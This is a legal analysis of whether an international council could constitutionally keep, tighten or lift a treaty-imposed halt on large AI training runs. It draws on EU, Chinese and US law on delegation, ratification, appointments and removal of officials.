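EU law has had its own nondelegation rule since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two bodies organised under Belgian private law run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. These bodies calculated what steel producers owed, and Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill.

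The Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering Meroni to pay. It held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under criteria strict enough for a court to check their use. The High Authority could not delegate wide discretion, because the recipient would then be choosing economic policy in its place. It also could not exempt the recipient from rules that would have bound the High Authority itself, such as the duty to give reasons. European judges have taken these limits more seriously than American judges have usually taken the intelligible principle test.

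The Court was more permissive in the 2014 short-selling case. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, which can deepen a market panic. A Union regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a Union agency, ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then still a member state, asked the Court to annul that power.

The Court upheld ESMA's power, finding it sufficiently limited and open to judicial review, even though ESMA's rules could apply to the whole market. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or the stability of the financial system, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consider specified effects, consult the European Systemic Risk Board and review any ban at least every three months.

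An emergency power to tighten an AI halt could follow that pattern. The treaty might let the Director-General lower the ceiling for thirty days, but only after a specified finding and only if national regulators had failed to respond. A general power to change which research is forbidden would look far more like the discretion that *Meroni* ruled out.

ESMA, however, is a Union body whose decisions the Court of Justice can annul, while an AI council would be outside the Union. The Court came close to this problem in Opinion 1/76 (1977), on a proposed fund with Switzerland that would pay owners to take surplus barges out of service. It did not decide whether the Union could give lawmaking power to an international body, because the fund's organs had only executive tasks. The case law therefore leaves open whether the Union could give a council the power to set general limits.

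Treaty bodies can make rules with effect in Union law when the Union takes part in the decision. In *Sevince* (1990), the Court held that people could rely in national courts on decisions of a council that the European Community had set up with Turkey. The Union's treaties also provide for such decisions, by having governments agree on the Union's position before a treaty body adopts an act with legal effects. But the council in *Sevince* acted by agreement between the two sides, so a vote that overrode the Union's objection would be harder to defend on this precedent.

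### Outside courts and the autonomy of Union law

The Court of Justice also protects what it calls the autonomy of Union law. It insists on having the final word on what Union law means and on how the Union and its members divide their powers. A member government or a Union institution can ask for the Court's opinion before the Union concludes a treaty. If the opinion is negative, the Union may not join unless the parties change the agreement or the members revise the Union's own treaties.

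Opinion 2/13 (2014) blocked the Union from joining the European Convention on Human Rights under a draft agreement that all its members supported. One problem was that the human rights court in Strasbourg might have to decide whether the Union or a member was responsible for a violation, which would require it to interpret the division of powers between them. Another was that members might take disputes about Union law to that court.

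The first problem could easily arise under an AI treaty that the Union and its members had joined together. If a company in France exceeded the training ceiling, the treaty body might have to decide whether France or the Union should have prevented it. The answer could depend on whether the AI Act covered the training run.

The Court accepted a solution to this in Opinion 1/17 (2019), on CETA's investment tribunals. The Union itself decides whether it or a member state should answer an investor's claim. The tribunals may consider Union law only as a fact, and their interpretation does not bind anyone in the Union. The Court also checked that investors could not use claims for compensation to force the Union to lower the level of public protection it had democratically chosen.

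A council that tightened an AI halt would rarely violate that last principle, since it would normally be asking for more protection. Lifting the halt could be harder. The Union could keep its own ban if the treaty merely allowed states to permit training again, but if the treaty gave companies a right to resume training, the Union might have to drop a rule it still wanted, and the Court would have reason to object. Even without such a conflict, the Court can annul the Union measure that carries out an international decision, as it did in *Kadi* (2008).

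### Ratification in China

In China, the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify or abrogate the important ones (*Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties*, 1990, English text from LexisNexis). A treaty imposing an AI halt would almost certainly count as important.

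The procedure can be quick. China signed a convention to found an International Organization for Mediation on 30 May 2025, and NPC Observer (2025) reported that ratification of the convention was on the agenda for a session starting on 24 June.

The important decision comes before a treaty reaches the Standing Committee, because the Communist Party leadership has normally approved it by then. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) describes the State Council's measures on concluding treaties, in force since January 2023. They require officials to report a treaty that affects vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it.

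Article 19 of the 1990 *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs) requires the same procedure for amending, abrogating or leaving a treaty as for concluding it. This suggests that the Standing Committee should approve any amendment a council made to the AI treaty. A new ceiling that the treaty already authorised the council to set may not count as an amendment, and Article 19 does not mention such decisions.

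### A constitutional limit without a court

China passed its first general statute on foreign relations in 2023. Article 30 provides that treaties "shall not contravene the Constitution", according to the official English text in Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023). In a study of constitutional review with the same title, the Chinese scholar Mo (2025) calls this the first explicit ranking of treaties and the constitution in a Chinese statute. Mo thinks it gives constitutional review a new legal basis and strengthens the constitution's authority.

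A Chinese lawyer could argue that an AI council making binding rules for Chinese companies would be using legislative power that the constitution gives to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. But the Standing Committee also interprets the constitution and supervises its enforcement, so it would be judging its own decision to ratify the treaty. The full Congress can alter or annul the Standing Committee's inappropriate decisions, though it usually meets once a year and has little history of open disagreement. No court can do so, and a Chinese AI company could not bring the kind of complaint that German voters brought against CETA.

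So Article 30 is a real legal rule, but it would be unlikely to stop a treaty the leadership wanted. The effective limit is political. Article 5 of the same law places foreign relations under the Party's leadership. Tang (2024), in *Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China*, also points to Article 4, which reaffirms respect for sovereignty and non-interference. China's leaders could decide that a treaty they had freely accepted was consistent with these foreign policy principles.

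Article 31 matters more after ratification. It requires China to implement its treaties, but doing so "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, considers this the most worrying article in the statute, because officials could interpret its vague words more broadly as relations with the United States deteriorate. If the council tightened the halt and Chinese leaders saw the new ceiling as a threat to national security, Article 31 would give them a domestic reason not to apply it. It would not give them an excuse towards other states, because China is a party to the Vienna Convention. American presidents and Congresses can also decide to break a treaty, but the open-ended exception in the Chinese statute makes a breach easier to justify.

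### China's record with binding decisions

Under Article 35 of the 2023 law, China's Foreign Ministry publishes binding Security Council sanctions resolutions as notices, and government departments and provinces then carry them out. Organisations and individuals in China must comply. This gives an outside body's decisions domestic effect without a new statute each time, and China could copy the procedure for an AI council. But it is limited evidence that China would accept being overruled, because China can veto any such resolution.

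The World Trade Organization is a better test, since its panels can rule against China without China's consent. In 2014 they found that Chinese export quotas on rare earths and two other groups of metals broke trade rules, and China ended the quotas at the start of 2015. The Chinese government says it respects such rulings. Foreign critics accept that it usually changes the disputed measure, but complain that it sometimes brings back similar policies in another form.

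China has been much less willing to accept binding rulings where it sees territory at stake. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea over Chinese claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, which it had excluded from compulsory settlement in 2006. The tribunal disagreed, and in July 2016 it rejected most of the Chinese claims. China's Foreign Ministry declared the award "null and void".

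China officially argued that the tribunal had exceeded its powers, an argument that did not depend on the Chinese constitution. An AI body with vague powers would invite the same response. If the body extended the ban to a field of research that the treaty did not clearly mention, China could accept the treaty and still deny that the decision bound it.

Inspections may be less of an obstacle than they first appear, because China has admitted international inspectors to chemical sites since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Those inspectors check declared facilities under agreed procedures, but they don't decide whether a Chinese company may start a project. None of these precedents gave inspectors nearly as much power as American inspectors would have in China under the Scher draft.

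## Whether keeping or lifting a halt counts as making law

Many of the national limits on treaty bodies apply only when a body makes rules. American supporters of an AI halt could try to avoid those limits with a conditional statute, in which Congress writes the ban and the treaty body makes a finding that ends it. They would argue that only Congress has made law. Opponents would reply that a finding such as "training is now safe" is really a political decision. The Supreme Court has accepted conditional statutes since 1813, but in its three leading cases the President made the finding.

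### The President's findings in three trade cases

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France both interfered with American shipping. Congress banned imports from both in 1809, and the ban expired on 1 May 1810. Congress passed a new act that day, under which, if one country stopped violating America's neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the country that had not. The President was to declare the change by proclamation. James Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had changed its policy. Britain had not followed by February 1811, so the ban on British goods revived.

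The brig *Aurora* left Liverpool in December, and officials seized its cargo in New Orleans the following February. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813), the claimant's lawyer, Joseph Ingersoll, argued that making a law depend on a proclamation gives the proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer answered that Congress had only prescribed how to prove a fact. Justice William Johnson sided with the government, writing in a few lines that Congress could revive the act "either expressly or conditionally" and that the old expiry date did not stop Congress from extending the ban when later events occurred.

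Ingersoll also complained that nobody could have known, when the ship sailed, whether Britain would change its policy in time, but the Court still upheld the forfeiture of the cargo. An AI company could make the same complaint if an extension took effect halfway through a training run. The justices also did not ask whether Madison's finding was correct. Historians generally think it was wrong, because he had relied on a misleading letter from Napoleon's foreign minister.

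The U.S. Supreme Court explained the theory more fully in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the President found that a country exporting them imposed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country. Duties that Congress had already set, such as three cents a pound on coffee, would then apply. Justice John Marshall Harlan described the President as the "mere agent of the lawmaking department", with discretion only over how long the suspension lasted.

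The importers had also claimed that the Act let the President make treaties. Harlan dismissed this in two sentences, and the question has not come up again, according to Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*.

Harlan listed many earlier conditional statutes, and one is unusually close to an AI halt because it made prohibition the default and let officials lift it on a finding of safety. In 1866 Congress banned imports of cattle and hides from every foreign country, to keep out disease. The Treasury Secretary could suspend the ban for a country once he determined that its cattle would not tend to spread infection, and the President could end the ban when he judged that imports would be "without danger". Nobody in *Field* was challenging the cattle law, so it is evidence of what Congress used to do rather than a precedent.

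Justice Lucius Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Melville Fuller, thought the 1810 law was valid and the 1890 provision was not. In 1810, Congress had defined the event and left the President only to determine whether it had happened. The 1890 provision let the President decide whether foreign duties were unreasonable and how long the response should last, which Lamar considered making trade policy. The Court rejected his view, but his distinction is still the best starting point for challenging an AI statute.

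In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the finding also determined the size of a duty. Congress had told the President to adjust tariffs by up to 50 per cent to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. An expert commission had to investigate and hold hearings first, but it could not set a duty itself. President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on the chemical barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the most the limit allowed. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the law in the opinion that introduced the intelligible principle test.

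### When a foreign body makes the finding

Congress has often made American law depend on conditions abroad, such as a change in French policy, other countries' tariffs and German production costs. Taft also mentioned state laws that take effect only if local residents vote for them. The residents are not officials, so he evidently did not think only the executive could trigger a law. In *Currin v. Wallace*, tobacco growers had a similar role under a federal statute.

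This helps a treaty body only to a limited extent. France changed its policy, or pretended to, for its own purposes, and an American President decided whether the change met Congress's condition. A treaty body would itself decide whether the condition for lifting an American ban had been met. Local voters and tobacco growers also make such decisions, but they are Americans and must live under the resulting rules. Harlan's description of an agent of Congress is also a poor fit for a council of foreign governments.

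The reasoning in *Field* and *Hampton* probably still applies when an international body makes the finding instead of the President, if the body has little left to decide. If Congress has described a test precisely and the body reports the result, the body acts much like an expert witness. The more judgment the body has to exercise, the more it matters that the President made the findings in those cases.

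The executive branch took a stricter view of the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which depended on the President certifying a World Trade Organization waiver or a Security Council decision. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Signing the Clean Diamond Trade Act*, wrote that a duty to certify would raise a "serious question" of delegating legislative power to international bodies. He claimed discretion to issue or withdraw a certificate, and denied that later changes to the international diamond scheme could bind a President without new legislation.

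Three months later Bush (2003) certified the waiver, "exercising my discretion under the Act". A signing statement is only the President's opinion, and presidents have an interest in reading duties as discretion, but this one shows how a future administration might treat an AI statute. It also implies that requiring the President to make even a simple finding, whether a waiver is in force, is constitutionally risky.

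### One ban in three versions

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. It could give the treaty body one of three roles:

- In the *test version*, the ban lasts until the body certifies that developers have passed a safety test listed in the statute.
- In the *judgement version*, the ban lasts until the body judges that training above the limit is safe.
- In the *threshold version*, the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP and is then whatever the body sets from time to time.

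The four decisions would have these effects on American law:

| Decision | Test version | Judgement version | Threshold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Congress's ban continues | Congress's ban continues, even if the body refuses to lift it | The current limit continues; Congress chose it only if the body has never changed it |
| Extend | Arises only if Congress adds an expiry date; a failed test could then trigger the extension | Arises only if Congress adds an expiry date; the body's opinion could then trigger the extension | Arises only if Congress adds an expiry date and says what triggers an extension |
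| Tighten | Needs a new statute | Needs a new statute | The body creates a prohibition that Congress did not choose |
| Lift | The ban ends on a condition Congress described | The ban ends when the body thinks the risk acceptable | The body raises the limit without having to find anything |

Keeping the ban is the easiest case. If the body's members quarrel and it never meets, then under the test and judgement versions a company is in the same position as on the day the ban took effect. A prosecutor could prove the offence without mentioning the body's views, so the body has added no rule by failing to act. A formal refusal to lift the ban adds no rule either, although the company could fairly complain that foreigners had used power over it. That complaint is mainly about who may hold power over Americans.

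This answer depends on Congress having made the ban the default. If training were instead legal until the body found it dangerous, each finding would impose a new prohibition. The closest existing parallel to a default ban is the Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide, with exemptions that the parties had to approve.

*The Brig Aurora* directly supports an extension, since Congress had let a ban expire and then made its return depend on a later finding. Congress could likewise pass a five-year AI ban that continues for two more years if the body certifies that no developer has passed the test. A seven-year ban that ends after five if the body certifies that a developer has passed would be safer, because Congress itself would have imposed the sixth year. The two laws have the same result if the body reaches a finding, but if it deadlocks, the five-year ban lapses and the seven-year ban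 continues.

Tightening the limit is different because it changes what Congress prohibited. Harlan and Taft both quoted an Ohio judge who defined the power to make law as one that "necessarily involves a discretion as to what it shall be". Under the threshold version, when the body lowers the limit, it forbids training runs that Congress never voted to forbid, and the statute does not specify what would justify forbidding them.

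That version resembles one of the two laws the Court struck down in 1935. Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, the statute gave him no policy for deciding when to use the power and did not require him to make a finding first. The law's narrow subject did not save it, so the narrowness of an AI limit might not save the threshold version.

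Congress could make tightening the limit more like *Field* by writing the lower limits itself. The statute might lower the limit to 10^23 FLOP once the body certifies that a model trained below the old limit has reached a listed capability, such as designing a pathogen without expert help. Congress would then have voted on both limits and on the event that triggers the change.

*Hampton* offers more flexibility through a formula and a cap, but its 50 per cent cap would be too small here because the body could lower the limit only to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as the treaty drafters assume, the body would reach that floor in under eight months. Congress would have to allow a wider range or vote again fairly often.

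Lifting the halt under the test version carries out Congress's instruction, whereas repealing a statute is lawmaking, but the two can look alike. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending and tax provisions shortly after signing them. The majority distinguished *Field* partly because the 1890 President had acted on conditions that arose after the statute passed, and had a duty to act once he found them. A President who cancelled a provision was rejecting Congress's policy. A treaty body that certifies a new test result resembles the President in *Field*, while one that raises the limit because its members have lost interest in the halt looks more like the President in *Clinton*.

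Lifting the halt ends a state's international duty to forbid training but does not normally oblige the state to permit any. Under the test version, American companies could therefore resume training only because Congress had tied its own ban to the body's certificate. If Congress wanted to keep a say, it could require the President to agree before the ban ended.

A company that challenged the test version might persuade the court that it was unconstitutional and still lose the case. The importers in *Field* dealt in woollens and lace, so they hoped the whole tariff would fall along with the provision on sugar and coffee. Lamar and Fuller thought that provision was void, but they voted against the importers because the rest of the Act could stand without it. If a court struck down a treaty body's power to end an AI ban, it might leave the ban in place with no provision for lifting it. Or it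 might conclude that Congress would never have passed the ban without such a provision, and strike down both. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by naming the President to make the finding if a court struck down the treaty body's power.

### Drugs that treaties require the United States to control

Section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, part of the Controlled Substances Act, has used a treaty body's decisions to trigger American prohibitions since 1970. If treaties in effect on 27 October 1970 oblige the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it. Congress fixed the set of treaties but left the set of drugs open, so a drug that the United Nations lists later can still trigger the duty.

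This goes further than the test version of an AI ban, since each new listing tightens the law. But a listing does not change American law by itself. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has to issue an order on the Attorney General's behalf, and it chooses among five schedules, from Schedule I (the strictest) to Schedule V (the mildest).

In 2018, American health officials thought Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, would need no control if there were no treaty. The DEA believed the treaty required some control, so it put the medicine in Schedule V. The agency could choose lighter controls but did not think it could impose none. Two years later, it decided the medicine no longer needed to be controlled.

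The rules for psychotropic substances, such as LSD and amphetamines, leave much more to American officials. A separate 1971 treaty covers these drugs, and Congress passed the Psychotropic Substances Act of 1978 to prepare for joining it. When the World Health Organization sends information that could lead to a new listing, the government must publish a notice and invite comments. The health secretary then makes a recommendation, which binds the American delegate in the negotiations.

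If the treaty's deadline arrives before the American proceedings finish, the Attorney General issues a temporary order. Under the U.S. Code, the order must place the drug in Schedule IV or V, impose only the minimum controls the treaty requires, and exempt the drug from any domestic provision the treaty does not require. In some cases the government also notifies the United Nations that it accepts the listing only in part, as the treaty permits. The Code also includes Congress's finding that the treaty will not interfere with genuine research or with ethical medical practice as the American health secretary defines it.

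An AI statute could copy most of this. An agency might respond to a thirty-day emergency order with a temporary rule that does only what the treaty requires, while it takes comments on a longer-lasting rule. Partial acceptance would be harder to copy, because an AI halt would lose much of its value if the United States or China could accept only part of a new limit.

The two drug lawyers who criticized section 811(d)(1) in 2023 saw no such safeguards in it. They argued that the United Nations in effect writes American criminal law, since the DEA treats the order as compulsory and has no control over the listing. They compared the provision with a health regulation that relied on standards written by a private board of actuaries. In a dissent, Judge James Ho had called that regulation an unconstitutional grant of lawmaking power. The lawyers considered the drug provision worse because its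 consequences are criminal and the people who decide are not from the United States.

The point about compulsion is strong. Madison and Coolidge had to determine a fact before they acted, whereas section 811(d)(1) does not require the Attorney General to determine anything about the drug. But the treaty lets the United Nations add a new drug only if its liability to abuse and its ill effects are similar to those of drugs already on the list. Congress knew that standard in 1970, and courts have accepted vaguer ones. A treaty that let an AI body ban only research as dangerous as some listed example could rely on the same defence.

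The Supreme Court has never ruled on section 811(d)(1), but in *Touby v. United States* (1991) it unanimously upheld a neighbouring provision that let the Attorney General temporarily put a drug in Schedule I to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The provision let an official create a crime on short notice, but the Court accepted it because Congress had said what he must consider. Under *Touby*, Congress can let an American official tighten a criminal ban when he finds a danger. The Court did not decide whether Congress can require the official to follow a vote in Vienna.

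Lower courts have mostly dealt with how much the treaty requires. In a 1977 case brought by a marijuana legalisation group, the D.C. Circuit held that the treaty sets a minimum level of control. If more than one American schedule would meet that minimum, officials must use the ordinary scientific process to choose between them. The court limited the treaty's domestic effect by interpreting the statute, much as it later did in the methyl bromide case.

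Drug treaties also show that lifting an international restriction need not change domestic law. In December 2020 the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the treaty's strictest category. The treaty sets minimum controls and lets countries go further, so the vote did not require the United States to relax its own controls, and American law did not change as a result. But in 1967 Harry Anslinger, formerly the head of federal drug enforcement, had urged senators to join the drug treaty partly because its obligations would help the government resist legalisation. An AI treaty could similarly make a domestic ban harder to repeal, even one that Congress had written itself.

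### Whether "safe to resume" is a fact

Suppose everyone on the treaty body agrees that a new class of training runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Whether that is safe enough depends on how bad the disaster would be, how much the models might benefit medicine or the economy, and how much risk the public will accept. Evaluators can estimate the probability, but they have no special authority over the other questions. Lamar would surely have called the judgement version a grant of power to make policy, and on this point he would be right.

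Supporters can reply that American law is full of such judgements. Harlan treated finding that duties were "unreasonable" as ascertaining a fact. According to Justia, Congress need not specify how hazardous is too hazardous, and the Court has openly accepted that officials with delegated power may have to make policy choices. A court that struck down every statute whose trigger involves some policy judgement would have to strike down much of American safety law.

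This reply works for a law that gives the judgement to the President or an agency. It works less well for a treaty body, which has no executive power. A judgement that would be ordinary administration at the Environmental Protection Agency could therefore count as lawmaking when a council of countries makes it. If keeping or lifting the halt depends on the council's judgement, the arrangement probably needs an American official who is free to disagree, given the distinction the Court drew between advice and decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

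The test version deals with the objection by having Congress choose the acceptable risk. The statute could name the evaluation, the capability it must rule out and the error rate it may have. But if the body may revise the test, or if the statute requires "adequate" evidence of safety, the body decides what risk is acceptable, as it does in the judgement version.

The scientific problem seems more serious than the legal one. Nobody has yet produced a test that would reliably show that a much more capable model is safe, and Scher and colleagues left the conditions for lifting their halt open. Congress might therefore have to choose between a precise test that measures the wrong thing and a sensible judgement that is harder to defend in court. A reasonable compromise would be to make passing the test necessary but not sufficient. The international body would certify the result, and the President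 would then decide whether training may resume.

### What a court would have to decide

A prosecution over a drug that the DEA controlled only because of section 811(d)(1) could bring the Supreme Court closest to an answer. The defendant would argue that a foreign vote had created the crime. If the Court upheld the conviction because Congress may make a criminal law depend on a treaty body's decision, the test version would be safe, and some forms of tightening might be too. If the Court upheld it because the DEA had chosen the schedule, an AI statute would still need an American official to act on the body's decision before it bound a company. A ruling for the defendant would threaten the threshold version most. The test version could survive such a ruling because Congress wrote that prohibition and the treaty body can only end it.

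No drug case would settle whether a treaty body's certificate alone may end an American ban. That would require Congress to pass a statute that leaves the President no choice, and someone to challenge it. The Clean Diamond Trade Act might have been such a statute if President Bush had read it literally. An AI company might hesitate to sue if winning could leave it under a ban that only Congress could lift.

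## Whether people outside the United States government may hold the power

Even if Congress writes the whole ban on training, someone has to apply it by inspecting data centres, judging test results and deciding whether a particular run may continue. Article II of the Constitution gives the President the power to execute federal law and sets how the officers who help him are appointed. A Director-General chosen by a council of countries would be hard to reconcile with either rule. American lawyers argued over a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States was joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened one side's case.

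### Who counts as an officer

The Appointments Clause covers "Officers of the United States" but does not define them. The modern test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Leaders of Congress had chosen four of its six voting members. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, so these members could not make rules or bring lawsuits. They could still gather information, since Congress could have given that task to one of its own committees.

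An officer must also hold a continuing position, as the Court confirmed in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had picked the judges who heard the agency's cases. The Court held that these judges were officers because they had permanent posts, took testimony and issued decisions. It ordered a new hearing for Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of them had ruled against.

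People hired for a single job fall outside the Appointments Clause. *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites an 1890 case about a merchant whom the government chose to value goods in one customs dispute. He was not an officer because he acted "only occasionally and temporarily".

If the Director-General in the AI drafts worked for the federal government, he would plainly be an officer, because his post is lasting and he has emergency powers. An individual inspector is a harder case. The Office of Legal Counsel considers ordinary federal agents not to be officers, partly because they act for a superior who is one, but a Chinese inspector in Virginia would have no American superior.

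### Yoo's case against the chemical weapons inspectors

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter private plants, interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples. They regularly visit plants that make the most dangerous chemicals, and the treaty's Technical Secretariat picks others at random. Congress's technology office estimated that more than 10,000 American sites fell into the broadest category. Any member state can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any place in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's Executive Council can block it.

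Yoo argued in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that giving international inspectors power over private sites violated the Appointments Clause. A bill then before Congress would have made it illegal to refuse the inspectors entry, so their power would come from federal law. They would also look for breaches that could lead to prosecution, which is ordinary law enforcement. Yet no American official would choose the sites, direct the inspectors or be able to dismiss them. If the inspectors abused their power, American voters could not remove anyone responsible.

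Yoo would apply the Appointments Clause when federal law gives someone discretion over other people's legal rights, or at least when the task is a central government function such as law enforcement. He did not think every outsider who helps carry out federal policy must be an officer. An advisory committee has no authority over anyone, and an airline that searches luggage relies on its own rights as a carrier.

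*Buckley* partly answers him, because the Court let improperly appointed commissioners keep their power to investigate. Inspectors who report what they find are more like commissioners who investigate than commissioners who sue. But the Court was not considering international officials with a legal right to enter private factories.

Yoo proposed two ways to make the inspections constitutional. The Secretariat could sign an agreement with each plant, so that the owner's consent gave inspectors the right to enter, or prosecutors could be barred from using the inspectors' evidence against the owner. Neither would help much with an AI halt. A company might agree to visits but is unlikely to let a foreign official veto its training runs, and limits on evidence would not matter because a veto stops the work without a prosecution.

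In the implementing statute, Congress gave American officials some control over the inspectors' access to private sites. If an owner refuses entry, the statute requires a warrant, which for a challenge inspection must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Federal employees, including an FBI agent, accompany the inspectors. The President may refuse an inspection he thinks could threaten national security. People the inspectors harm can sue the United States.

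The Secretariat still chooses the sites, so the statute does not fully answer Yoo's objection. Nobody seems to have tested the objection in court. Congress could copy these safeguards for AI data centres fairly easily, but a warrant only lets inspectors enter, and it would not justify letting a foreign inspector forbid a company to train.

### The Justice Department's changing answer

Lawyers at the Justice Department replied in 1996 that the clause applies only to people who already work for the federal government. In their view, international inspectors don't have to be appointed under Article II because they work for someone else. Yoo thought this reading would make the clause absurdly easy to avoid. He argued that Congress could have preserved the election commission's powers by giving them to Common Cause, an advocacy group, and could let the American Bar Association run courts-martial.

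The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) dropped the requirement of federal employment. It treated a position as an office if the position is continuing and carries part of the government's sovereign power, such as the power to bind private people for the public benefit. The opinion drew on an English case from 1700, in which the Crown argued that an officer is someone who has to do "with another's affairs against his will". An inspector who can veto a training run fits that description well. But the opinion expressly declined to address the limits on giving power to people outside the federal government, so it did not adopt Yoo's conclusion.

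In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel tried to reconcile the two opinions. It concluded that the clause covers only positions that are part of the federal government for constitutional purposes, whatever label Congress gives them. It took this test from the Supreme Court's Amtrak cases and also relied on a 2020 decision about Puerto Rico's financial oversight board. Congress had created the board, but its members were not federal officers because their powers were mainly local.

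The 2025 opinion does not discuss treaty bodies. Its reasoning would probably put the AI drafts' Director-General outside the clause, because several states would create the post and the United States would not control it. That would help the treaty's supporters on this point, but the same opinion also applies the rule from *Sunshine Anthracite Coal* that private bodies outside the government must work "subordinately" to a federal agency. If courts applied that rule to treaty bodies, a Director-General who took no orders from an American agency would fail it.

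### From the Jay Treaty to the trade panels

Supporters can also point to past practice, such as the Jay Treaty's debt commission, which is part of McGinnis's historical evidence. It had five members, and Britain supplied the fifth after winning a drawing of lots. The two American commissioners walked out in 1799, and in 1802 the United States agreed to pay a lump sum of £600,000 instead. But the commission had no power to order private Americans to do anything, and the American government would have paid its awards if it had finished its work.

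The trade panels come closer to regulating private business. When American officials find that a foreign company is selling goods at unfairly low prices or with subsidies, they can impose extra duties. The losing side would normally appeal to an American court, but since 1989 an agreement with Canada has allowed a panel of five people from the two countries to hear the appeal instead. The North American Free Trade Agreement extended these panels to Mexico in 1994, and the agreement that replaced it in 2020 kept them.

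Each government chooses two of the five panellists, and the two governments agree on the fifth or draw lots, so Americans may be in the minority. The panel applies American law, much as an American judge would. If it finds a mistake, it sends the case back to the American agency, which must act consistently with the ruling.

Congress saw that this might be unconstitutional, so it provided that if a court strikes down the duty to follow the panels, the President may accept their rulings on behalf of the United States. In December 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed an order that would accept all of the rulings in advance if that happened. The order would make the President formally responsible for each ruling without requiring anyone in the White House to review it.

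Neither of the main court challenges resolved the question. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case by the American Coalition for Competitive Trade because the group could not show that the panels had injured it or its members. American lumber producers had a more concrete complaint when they sued in 2005, after panel rulings had undermined the duties on their Canadian competitors. The court dismissed that case after the two governments settled the lumber dispute the next year.

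The panels have worked for over 35 years without a ruling on whether the Constitution allows them. Long practice carries some weight in American constitutional law, but this practice is a limited guide to an AI treaty. The panels do a court's job and deal with duties at the border, and their members sit for one dispute, rather like the merchant in the 1890 case. An AI body would have permanent staff and would decide what companies may do with their own computers.

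### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

The argument over appointments is about who chooses an official, while the Supreme Court's newer cases are about who can dismiss one. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and ended the protection from dismissal for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the commission in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the statute required a reason such as neglect of duty.

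Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Article II gives all the executive power to the President alone, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to the President, who must be free to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and the majority considered all of this executive. Roberts wrote that when an agency "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, "it exercises executive power". The Supreme Court did not define the outer limits of executive power and left open whether some functions traditionally outside the executive branch might be exempt.

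The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that the early history is much less clear than Roberts claimed. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but wondered whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that he thought the ruling might lead courts to look again at the nondelegation doctrine.

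The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of making false statements on mortgage agreements. Five justices thought she would probably win because he had not given her a proper chance to respond. As Paul, Weiss explain, they also accepted the governors' protection from dismissal because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept independent of the President.

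In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls the *Cook* ruling narrow. The ruling's reasoning about the early banks would cover few other institutions. Neither *Cook* nor the FTC case involved a treaty body.

### Does the rule reach a foreign body?

If Congress made it a crime to continue a training run after the treaty's technical body had found it dangerous, American prosecutors would bring every case, but the finding would come from people the President cannot dismiss.

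A company could argue that *Slaughter* forbids this. The Court looked at what the FTC does to private parties, and the technical body's finding would change the company's legal position as much as an FTC order would. The majority also treated filling in the details of a statute as executive work. So the council's power to lower the ceiling would belong to Congress if it is lawmaking, or to the President if it is carrying out a law.

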